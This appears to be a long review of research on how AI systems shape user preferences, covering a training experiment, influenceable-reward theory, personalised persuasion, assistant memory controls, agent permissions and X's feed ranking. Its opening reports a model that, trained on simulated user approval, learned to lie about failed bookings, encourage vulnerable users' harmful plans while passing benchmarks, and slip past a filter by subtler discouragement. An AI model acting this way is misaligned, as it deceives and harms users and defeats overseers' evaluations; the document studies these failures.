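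The researchers trained the model in a loop. It talked to simulated users, another language model gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on their behalf, and training made the approved answers more likely. The updated model then held the next round of conversations. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from single answers marked good or bad and does not need pairs to compare. The researchers did not instruct the model to manipulate anyone, and they started with a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all of the situations.

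There were about 128,000 starting situations of four kinds:

| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Someone confides a temptation, such as drug use, as if to a therapist | Support for the temptation | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Someone wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of their sight | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk them out of the trip |
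| Someone is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good short-term experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Someone asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded them, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Users in the first group, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. Those in the second group were independent and rewarded sound advice.

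Even when only 2% of users belonged to the susceptible group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. A follow-up test found the same pattern when the descriptions did not call these users gullible. The model needed only some cue that distinguished the groups, because treating them differently earned more approval than treating them alike. Two per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time would have been ten million people, but the 2% was a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how many real users are susceptible.

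Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. The model trained with a group of users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. OpenAI's new tests for sycophancy are therefore less reassuring, because an average over ordinary prompts can miss behaviour that appears only with certain people.

Two remedies worked only partly. The researchers mixed ordinary safety training data into each round, up to 75% of the total, which improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful-looking conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the reservation but learned to discourage the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter had trouble recognising this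 subtler tactic as harmful.

The experiment's obvious weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, make some of the simulated users gullible or dependent. They concede that the set-up in which a harmful choice turns out well is unrealistic. Still, Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion weights. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about them, while users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. Training a separate model for each user would probably make this targeted exploitation worse.

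Later work with real people supports one of the experiment's assumptions, that people reward agreement. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 participants discussed a controversial topic for a few minutes with a version of GPT-5 that argued for or against it. They found the model more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Yet Rahman and colleagues point out that the participants' opinions changed most after talking to a model that disagreed with them. A system that changes people's views may therefore get lower ratings than one that leaves them as they were, which is some reason to doubt that ratings can measure influence at all.

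### When the system can change its own judge

The formula for noisy choices assumed that a person has one fixed reward, which the system has to discover. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person has a cognitive state θ (theta), which includes everything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an action a, written R(θ, a), depends on the state of the person judging it. The system's action also affects the person's next state.

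The difficulty is to decide whose judgement should count. Over a period of H steps, three natural objectives are:

- real-time reward = sum of R(θₜ, aₜ), where the person judges each action as they are at that step
- initial reward = sum of R(θ₀, aₜ), where the person as they were at the start judges every action
- final reward = sum of R(θ_H, aₜ), where the person as they are at the end judges every action

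The paper's example has two states. Bob at first wants no conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more, and if it stops, he returns to his original state. The original Bob gives each conspiracy theory −100, and the converted Bob gives it +100. To keep the sums simple, let doing nothing score 0. The system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories for three steps:

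| Objective | Score for three steps of conspiracy theories | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Convert Bob |
| Initial reward | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Convert Bob |

All three objectives use the same facts and Bob's sincere judgements but give different results. Under real-time reward, the system loses 100 in the first step and regains it in the second, so converting Bob produces a net gain from the third step onwards. If it lost 1,000 in the first step instead, it would need twelve steps to reach a net gain. Carroll and colleagues prove that when influence moves a person permanently from one state to another, and the average real-time reward afterwards is higher than the best average available without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to make the change,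 however much reward it loses at first.

This complicates OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer view helps against influence that people come to regret. In another of the paper's examples, a system that optimises only for the next step chooses clickbait, but stops doing so once the calculation includes the user's later disappointment. The same may be true of flattery if people tire of it. But a longer view also rewards slowly changing a person into someone easier to please, who would then report being satisfied.

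The initial objective protects Bob in this case, but it has two serious faults. If the system first measures his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one, even if he later begins to change his mind. It can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that optimises for his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him in that life.

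Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. One of the most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as with no system. Under this rule, the system leaves Bob alone, because the original Bob objects to being converted. But whenever the versions disagree strongly enough, the system can't act at all. The mathematics can't determine which influence is legitimate, because it describes only states, actions and scores. The same numbers could describe someone who hated exercise until a coach got them started, and many of us would approve of that influence.

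In their view, standard preference fine-tuning comes closest to the final objective because people judge an answer after reading it. By then the answer may already have persuaded or flattered them. The same is true of a thumbs-up, and may be true of a later correction.

### Noticing personalised advice and following it anyway

If people could recognise influence and discount it, awareness might be enough to protect their independence. Rahman and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to each rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments. The data came from real companies, chosen so that any ranking was defensible.

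Each participant then discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes and ranked the companies again. GPT-5.4 argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the software had assigned to it in advance, regardless of what the participant thought. Participants learned this only at the end.

The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation separately. In half the conversations, the model matched its style to the participant's personality. In half, it tied its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, and every reply included at least one concrete fact about their life, such as their job or household income. The financial evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same throughout.

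When the model tied its arguments to participants' personal circumstances, 59.2% of them changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't, and the odds of a larger move towards the model's ranking roughly doubled. Matching the participant's style had no effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The arguments had some effect even without either kind of personalisation, as 26.7% of participants in that group changed their ranking.

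Participants rated the personalised advice as more tailored to them (5.57 against 3.39 on a seven-point scale) and felt that it had influenced them more (5.20 against 4.46). But their ratings of the model's quality, correctness, intelligence and trustworthiness did not detectably change. A company that looked only at those four ratings would have seen almost no sign that personalisation was changing decisions.

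The result is limited because participants invested no money and gave their second ranking immediately after the conversation. They also scored how likely they were to invest in each company, and personalised arguments did not move these scores any further towards the model's recommendation. The effect was therefore clearer in the rankings than in willingness to invest. Since every ranking was defensible, the study can't show that anyone ended up with a worse one.

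A change of mind was also not necessarily a failure of independence, since someone's age and income are relevant to how they should invest. This case is troubling because the model had its conclusion before it had any information about the person. It could use the same job and income to argue for any of the six rankings. The personal facts affected only how persuasive the recommendation was, whereas good personal advice uses them to decide what to recommend.

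### Which influence a person would endorse

A good reply to all this is that influence is unavoidable. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people do not carry a finished set of preferences for a system to read. It draws on decades of psychology to show that preferences form through action, tools and other people. Even asking about a preference can alter it, since people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. An assistant that tried to leave its users' preferences untouched would still affect them by making some things easier than others.

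Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should acknowledge that systems influence preferences, and govern how they do so. Among other conditions, they want people to endorse the resulting changes on reflection, with sound information and without manipulation. Carroll and colleagues agree that most deployed systems will affect what people want, and add that beneficial influence may be the main point of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. If that is right, the independence question has to be whether the person would accept the kind of influence the system had on their responses, rather than whether it had any.

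This standard is more reasonable, but it leaves open when to ask the person. Approval afterwards is weak evidence, because the converted Bob sincerely endorses his conversion. Asking beforehand can bind people to preferences they no longer hold. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction. If the assistant keeps refusing, it overrides her change of mind. If it complies, it may be acting on a preference it produced itself, perhaps by soothing her worries about her health because that kept her satisfied.

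There is little to worry about when a person's earlier and later judgements agree. Someone who asks for help learning Spanish, and is glad of it a year later, has endorsed the influence both before and after it. For harder cases, Rahman and colleagues suggest that a system should disclose what outcome it is arguing for and whose objective that outcome serves, and should show an unpersonalised version of its argument beside the personalised one. The person could then see what the personal details had added before deciding.

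That would help with a single piece of advice, but it would not reveal a gradual change over months of use. To detect that, a company would need a comparison group whose assistants did not adapt to them, and would need to measure what both groups wanted at the start and at the end. This could show how much an assistant like Alice's tends to change people's wishes, but it could not prove what had changed Alice's own wishes.

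## Written instructions and stored memory in chat assistants

The memory a chat assistant shows its user is written in ordinary sentences. Personalised prompting of this kind came last in PRISM-X, but people can read and change the text, so a correction ought to be at least as likely to work here as anywhere else.

### How a sentence about the user reaches the model

Custom instructions go into every prompt, but old chats soon become too long to include, so software has to search them for relevant passages. Sampson and Bogen (2025) explain in *It’s (Getting) Personal* that the search can compare meanings instead of exact words, so a question about dinner can retrieve a sentence about being vegetarian.

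ChatGPT, Claude (Anthropic's assistant) and Gemini (Google's) all combine standing instructions that the user writes with material from past chats. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes", which a user can type into the settings or ask Gemini to remember during a chat.

The assistant writes other entries itself. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories are details that the user asked ChatGPT to keep, or that it saved unprompted as useful context. A newer version continually updates a broader summary instead of keeping a list. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves separate topics during a conversation, whether or not the user asks.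 On paid plans it can also search old chats when the user refers to them.

Anthropic turns memory on by default for individual accounts. In August 2025, Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced the same default for learning from past chats, though connecting other Google apps is optional. Many users therefore never initially choose whether to use memory. This is a problem for continuous consent, which could at best explain how a sound first agreement stays valid.

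The companies differ in how much they let the user see. Anthropic lists everything Claude remembers under topics that the user can open. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary is a high-level view that may leave things out, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it. Google says only that Gemini "will try to" reference or explain what it used from connected apps.

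### One preference, from statement to deletion

Suppose a user writes, "I am vegetarian. What can I cook tonight?" ChatGPT may save the first sentence as a memory. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* lists dietary preferences among the details people ask ChatGPT to remember. ChatGPT may also use the saved preference to word a web search for restaurants, so a steakhouse might not appear in the results.

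What Claude stores about a preference may depend on the user's reasons for it. By default, Claude does not save information about topics such as health or religious belief. Anthropic doesn't name diet among these topics, but someone who is vegetarian because of kidney disease or their faith may have to switch on a separate setting before Claude will remember why.

A year later, the user starts eating fish. They can edit Claude's topic or tell Claude about the change, and the new version applies from the next conversation. ChatGPT also accepts corrections in the chat, in the summary or in a saved memory. The user can therefore fully revise the preference without requesting enough fish recipes to outweigh a year of vegetarian ones.

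Getting rid of the old version everywhere is harder:

| What the user does | What can remain in ChatGPT | What can remain in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the stored entry | The old statement in past chats, files and connected apps | The old statement in past chats, which Claude can search on paid plans |
| Deletes the original chat | A separate saved memory made from it | Memory entries made from it |
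| Deletes the stored entry | The original chat, and logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days | The original chat |
| Switches memory off | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user switches it on again | All entries after a pause, but none after a reset |

ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" button, which reduces future references to a fact but leaves its source in place. Someone who presses it and hears no more about vegetarian food could reasonably believe that the fact is gone. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to find and delete the memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and every other copy in summaries, archived chats, files and apps. If they left the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on, OpenAI may also have trained on the chat.

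Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* explains that deleting a Gemini chat also deletes its record in the user's activity log and anything Gemini created in the chat, such as documents. Users can edit or delete saved instructions separately in the settings.

These rules change, so even a careful user can't learn them once and rely on them. In August 2026, Anthropic still described an older design, used by then for some business customers, in which Claude rebuilt a single summary every 24 hours and removed deleted conversations from it. The new design takes corrections faster, but its entries remain after the chats they came from are deleted. The rules for employers changed too. In August, if an organisation switched memory off, everyone's entries were deleted immediately. By November, the entries stayed, and employees couldn't see or delete them until the organisation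 switched memory on again. Employees therefore lose the ability to respond while memory is off, although Claude also stops using the entries during that time.

An outdated statement in an old chat can be harmless. It was true when the user wrote it, and they may want to return to that chat. It causes problems when the software retrieves it without its date or ranks it above a newer statement. Keeping the history and marking which statement is current would serve most people better than erasing everything, but it wouldn't help someone who wants the information gone.

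### What people want an assistant to forget

The documentation describes controls but includes little about how people manage with them. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 Americans who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted what people wanted forgotten into 15 categories, some of which go beyond the usual lists of sensitive data, such as accounts of moments when a person felt emotionally vulnerable. The survey included only people who had wanted an assistant to forget something, so its figures can't show how common that is.

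Timing is a large part of why users find it difficult to control what an assistant remembers. A temporary chat keeps a conversation out of memory, but users have to choose it at the start, and they often realise only afterwards that they have said too much. If they switch memory off altogether, they also lose the entries they want. To delete single entries, they have to go back, find out what the assistant kept and recognise what should go.

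Xu and colleagues built an alternative called FENCE. The user chooses categories once, and the software keeps any conversation in those categories out of memory, though the assistant can still use what the user said within that conversation. The user can override the rule case by case. Fifteen people tried both FENCE and ordinary after-the-fact deletion. They described FENCE as more usable and trustworthy, and said they better understood what the system would remember. They particularly liked choosing the categories once, in advance.

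This is promising, though the group was small and everyone in it already wanted something forgotten. The rule also applies to whole conversations, so a user who mentions being vegetarian while talking about a divorce would lose the useful fact along with the painful one unless they intervened.

Another option is to let memories expire. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, point out that people normally forget much of what they tell each other, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. An AI system keeps everything unless somebody designs it to forget, so the company can review a shared history that the user only half remembers. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how much this troubles users.

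Anthropic already offers a form of expiry to some organisations. If an organisation sets its own retention period for chats, Claude's newer system deletes non-project memory entries that have not been updated within that period. Expiry suits plans and moods better than lasting traits. If an entry recording that someone is vegetarian expired, the assistant might start suggesting meat dishes.

### Lost corrections and persuasive descriptions

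Storing a person's corrections does not guarantee that a system will keep applying them. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an emotional-support companion called PAIR for 14 days. PAIR estimated how a person felt about an event, talked them through it, and carried their corrections and the results of its advice into later sessions. Across 1,093 sessions, participants still encountered repetitive advice and forgotten corrections, so a person could have to correct PAIR again in a later conversation.

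Average satisfaction would not have revealed the problem, because participants rated the guided conversations as more helpful over the two weeks. Their sense of being understood also had little to do with how closely PAIR's numerical estimates matched the emotions they reported. They felt understood when PAIR explored their situation and acknowledged their feelings. A provider would have to test corrections directly, for example by checking a week later whether the assistant still followed them.

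Showing people their user model has a different risk. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which participants chatted for a month with a chatbot called Day, then compared its inferences about their values with their own answers to a 57-item questionnaire. The two agreed moderately, with 63.6% of scores within one point of each other. Even so, five of 20 participants preferred the AI's portrait to their own.

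Some had good reasons. One realised she had misread some of the questions, and another said she always picked a middle option, which she attributed to Korean habits of answering. But others found the system's written reasoning so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves. Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily, and several participants noticed it in themselves as it happened.

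Inspecting a stored description therefore improves people's awareness at some risk to their independence, because a confident description can change the person who came to correct it. Hiding the description would be worse. A better precaution is to ask people to describe themselves before showing them the stored version. PRISM-X's test of old preferences would have been more informative if it had used the same order.

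Erasing everything an assistant remembers can also hurt people. In another month-long study with Day, one participant had built a warm relationship with it in Italian before a technical reset wiped its memory and changed its gender. She felt she had "lost [her] bestie". People need to be able to correct one thing an assistant remembers without losing the rest.

### A mathematical model of anchoring

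Editing a memory helps someone who has already changed their mind, but an assistant might also make people less likely to change their minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, July 2026) models this effect. Its variables are V, the person's values; M, the assistant's model of those values; and E, the values that would best suit the person's social circumstances. Each is a list of numbers, but treating each as a single number is enough to show how the model works.

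In the simplest version, with one person and one assistant, both change a little at each step:

change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

change in M = λ × (V − M)

α (alpha) sets how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its stored model of them. Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that this use may not be standard. w is how fast the person learns from their circumstances, and λ (lambda) is the assistant's learning rate. M is a fading average of the person's past. At λ = 0.1, if someone changes their mind completely and holds firm, the assistant needs seven updates to get more than halfway to the new view.

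Now let circumstances change at a steady speed v. The person ends up following at a constant distance:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With the paper's default of w = 0.05, a person under no influence from the assistant lags 20 steps behind. With the other defaults, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the lag doubles to 40 steps. Raising α, the strength of the assistant's pull, to 0.5 increases the lag to 120. If α stays at 0.1 but the assistant learns faster (λ = 0.5), the lag drops to 24. A strong pull adds the most lag when the assistant's picture of the person is out of date.

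The paper's theorem also includes the assistant's lag, since people delegate some tasks to it and it performs them according to M. Total error is a weighted average of the person's and the assistant's squared lags, where the weight depends on how often the person uses the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues prove that this error always rises as α rises, so within the model weaker influence is always better.

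Use of the assistant depends only on how closely M matches V. In the steady state, the gap between them is v / λ, whatever α is. A strongly influenced person therefore uses the assistant as often as a weakly influenced one, but falls further behind their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of situation a trust trap. This is a problem for continuous consent, because continued use would look the same in both cases. If flattery hides the mismatch between M and V, people use the assistant even more.

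The theorem assumes that circumstances keep moving at a constant speed, that α and λ stay fixed, and that the person has no friends to learn from. If circumstances stand still, everyone eventually catches up and the pull causes no loss. The proof also leaves out random fluctuations in what people want, which an anchor would help to steady. It counts any distance from E as a loss, so a vegetarian in a society of meat-eaters could be "maladapted". The researchers make no ethical claim for this measure, and accept that resisting society may sometimes be morally necessary.

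The model's most important assumption is that the assistant gets information about the world only through the person's past values, so it can only pull the person back towards them. A real assistant can speed up its user's learning by telling them about a new study on diet or an argument they had not considered. The parameter values are also settings for a simulation, not measurements of real users. The model shows how a stale memory could hold people back, but not whether ChatGPT or Claude does so.

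It also leaves out the memory page. A user who edits an entry sets M equal to V on that subject without waiting for the average to catch up. This is a good reason to let people read and change stored memory. But the pull acts before they change their mind, while the old entry still looks correct to them.

### Recovering a preference or forming one

An entry can also look correct because the assistant helped to create the preference it records. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two views of what users want. Machine-learning researchers tend to treat intent as latent but stable, meaning that users know what they want but have not fully said it, and the assistant's task is to recover it by asking questions or studying their history. Researchers in human-computer interaction treat intent as something people construct as they reflect and compare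 options, much as Kanwal and Tran argue about preferences in general.

A user might write, "Help me eat less meat." On the first view, the user already has an answer about whether fish is acceptable, and the assistant should ask. On the second, the user may not have decided, and might need to think about why they want to cut down. If the assistant immediately produces a week of fish recipes, the menu may settle the question. Jo and colleagues call this anchoring, where an early output becomes a reference point that is hard to move away from. The assistant might then save "eats fish but not meat" to memory. The user would later read this and agree, although the idea came from the menu.

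Better questions don't always solve this. Jo and colleagues tried two systems designed to work out what users want over a conversation. CollabLLM often produced polished answers before the user had made the important decisions, while Star-Gate tended to delay helping by asking generic questions. The scenarios were hand-picked, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how often it occurs.

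The first view is still right about much of what assistants store. A lifelong vegetarian has a preference that existed before the conversation, and Jo and colleagues accept that personalisation works for general preferences such as a favourite programming language. They worry more about unfamiliar tasks, where the assistant has little history to go on and the user is still exploring. They propose that the assistant estimate how developed the user's thinking is and leave more of the decisions to the user in the early stages. A simpler measure would be to record whether the user stated each entry, the assistant inferred it, or the user accepted it as a suggestion. The memory page could then show which entries most need review.

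### How a one-off permission becomes a standing one

Accepted suggestions matter more when an assistant can spend money. In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) imagine an agent that books work trips. The company's payment account is unavailable, so the user tells the agent to use their personal card this time and plans to claim the money back. For the next trip, the agent suggests the same card, and the user accepts because it is convenient. After a few more trips, the user is regularly lending money to their employer, an arrangement they never agreed to even though they approved each payment.

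In a similar example from Long and Chilton, a traveller says that a less convenient airport is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent turns this into a default that persists even when a short journey to the airport matters more. Both examples are illustrations, not observations of real users, but the mechanism is plausible. The agent proposes a default, the user accepts it to save time, and the agent treats the acceptance as further evidence for the default.

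When a system asks for consent every time, people stop reading the questions. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, studied agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting them to files, email and other software. These agents typically offer a choice between "Allow Once" and "Always Allow". Tired users click the first without checking what it permits, or choose the second to stop the interruptions. "Always Allow" then covers everything the tool can do. A user who lets an agent search a sales folder for a price list may also have let it search their entire home directory. The protocol provides no way to revoke a permission, so users can do so only if the application lets them.

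Li and colleagues examined 50 real sessions containing 1,435 tool uses, or about 29 per session. Asking each time would mean about 29 interruptions per session. Only 291 of those uses went beyond the limits of an existing permission, so asking only for those would mean about six per session.

Their system, ConLeash, offers permissions limited to, for example, a particular folder or recipient, and asks again when the agent goes outside those limits. It detected 278 of the 291 cases. In a trial with 16 people, participants granted these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted blanket ones in the ordinary interface, and 15 preferred ConLeash. The trial shows that people will use narrower options when they have them, but not whether they would still agree with their choices months later.

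Narrower limits alone would not solve the problem of the personal card. ConLeash defines a permission by what the agent reads, where the information goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does. This definition doesn't include why the user gave permission or when that reason ends. Another flight charged to the same card could therefore fall within the same limits, even after the company account is working again.

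Long and Chilton suggest asking at that point: "The company account is available again. Switch back?" The user then answers one question when their circumstances change, instead of one for every trip. The agent can ask it only if it stored the reason along with the permission, and no designer will anticipate every reason. Where the reason wasn't anticipated, an expiry date is a crude but simple safeguard. It adds an occasional question, but limits how long a permission can last after the user has forgotten giving it.

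## Clicks and viewing time: Twitter's ranking and YouTube's feedback buttons

A ranked feed, unlike an agent that asks before charging a card, rarely shows its users a question, so someone can use one for years without ever stating a preference.

### How a feed computes a score

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, publishes part of the code behind its default "For You" feed. In documentation from May 2026, X (2026) describes roughly these steps:

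1. The system fetches the user's recent history (what they liked, replied to and shared) and the list of accounts they follow.
2. It gathers candidate posts from those accounts and, by searching for similar material, from everyone else.
3. Filters remove posts that are too old or already seen, that contain words the user has muted, or that come from accounts they have muted or blocked.
4. A model based on Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post. These include clicking, replying, lingering over the post and pressing "not interested".
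5. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
6. It lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts those of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and sorts the posts by score.

The fifth step is a single formula:

score = sum of (weight × probability of the action)

Suppose two posts are left for a reader with a sore knee: a furious argument about a local politician and a physiotherapist's guide to knee exercises. The probabilities below are invented. The weights are rounded from values reported from X's code between August and November 2026 in The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026), Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* and Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. All three sources are from outside X, so the weights are approximate.

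| Action | Weight | Argument: probability | Argument: points | Exercises: probability | Exercises: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.3 | 50% | 0.15 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Read for ten seconds or more | 0.4 | 40% | 0.16 | 25% | 0.10 |
| Reply | 5 | 8% | 0.40 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.02 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Press "not interested" | −50 | 0.4% | −0.20 | 0.1% | −0.05 |
| Score | | | 0.53 | | 0.29 |

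The argument ranks first mainly because the reader is likely to reply to it. If asked which post she wanted, she would choose the exercises. Better predictions wouldn't change the order, because the model may already be predicting her behaviour correctly.

The large negative weight protects her only if she is likely enough to press "not interested". A 1% chance of her pressing it on the argument would lower the argument's score to 0.23 and put the exercises first. But someone who is busy composing a reply probably isn't that likely to press it.

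### What outsiders know about X's ranking

Twitter first released its ranking code in 2023, with a note that listed the weight of a reply as 27 times that of a like. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined a 2025 release. They traced the feed backwards from what the user sees and recorded every point where the code relied on something X had withheld. The missing parts included the models that predict people's actions and the real values of all 30 ranking weights, with zeros in their place in the public code.

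Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X published far more in August 2026, including weights. The Space Lab reported that copying a post's link then counted 40 times as much as liking it. The weights have kept changing since. By Mick's reading, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 after late November. In October, Musk announced models that would predict viewing time more accurately and find posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X did not disclose how much these would count relative to existing signals.

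A determined user can therefore learn that X treats lingering as a sign of interest, which partly answers the awareness question, but they can't learn much about their own case. X is piloting a page called "Under the Hood", which shows some users the labels that may limit the reach of their posts. The page doesn't show the predictions X makes about them as readers.

The published code also leaves some uses of the data unclear. Bekavac and Mayer found that when X switches on Grok's annotations, one of them labels each post's political inclination, for example as left, right or neutral. The 2025 code doesn't use this label for ranking, but it has a setting, off by default, that logs how many posts of each kind it served to each user. Outsiders can't see whether X turned this setting on, or confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

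### What Twitter's ranking added to people's own choices

Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts however the feed orders them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one to find out what ranking adds. The study, published in a journal in 2025, covers the system Twitter used before it became X.

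Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Each participant then judged about twenty tweets in random order, saying what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about their own side and the other side.

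The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers typically vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

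Ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each. They made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 SD. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets' content.

Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. A company that took time spent as approval would have concluded that users liked the feed's political tweets, even though they said they would rather see fewer of them. Across all topics, though, participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets, and the ranked feed made them feel both happier and angrier. Ranking by engagement did show people things they wanted, but it failed on politics, where a tweet can hold someone's attention because they dislike it.

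Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed removed tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore make their feeds calmer but more one-sided.

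Many tweets had tied scores, and when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets to choose from for each person, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil tweets from opponents.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users generally, and the study captured only one moment, so it can't show whether the feelings lasted. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on users' hostility to the other party over periods of up to three months. People also tend to follow accounts that the feed has shown them, so Twitter's ranking had partly shaped the chronological feed too, and the comparison may understate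 ranking's influence.

### Two selves with the same clicks

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes how a company could make bad recommendations even if it cared only about its users' welfare and not about advertising income. It compares the company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

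Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and measures welfare by what the reflective self gets. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then takes the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

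On average, the reflective self wants 1 / (1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self takes another p / (1 − p) items on average. These give the reflective self nothing and cost it W each. Adding the two phases gives:

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Now compare two invented feeds, both with v = 4 and W = 1:

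| | Satisfying feed | Hooking feed |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective self still wants more (q) | 80% | 50% |
| Item hooks the impulsive self (p) | 50% | 80% |
| Items wanted | 5 | 2 |
| Extra items | 1 | 4 |
| Average session | 6 | 6 |
| Net benefit | 5 × 3 − 1 = 14 | 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 |

Exchanging p and q does not change the distribution of session lengths, so a company could not tell from the lengths of even a billion sessions which of the two feeds it had.

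Experiments can mislead the company further. If it keeps making the hooking feed's items more likely to leave the user wanting another, sessions lengthen and benefit falls, until at p = 6/7 (about 86%) the average session is eight items long and the benefit is zero. Beyond that point, the reflective self stops opening the app, so the company sees engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quits.

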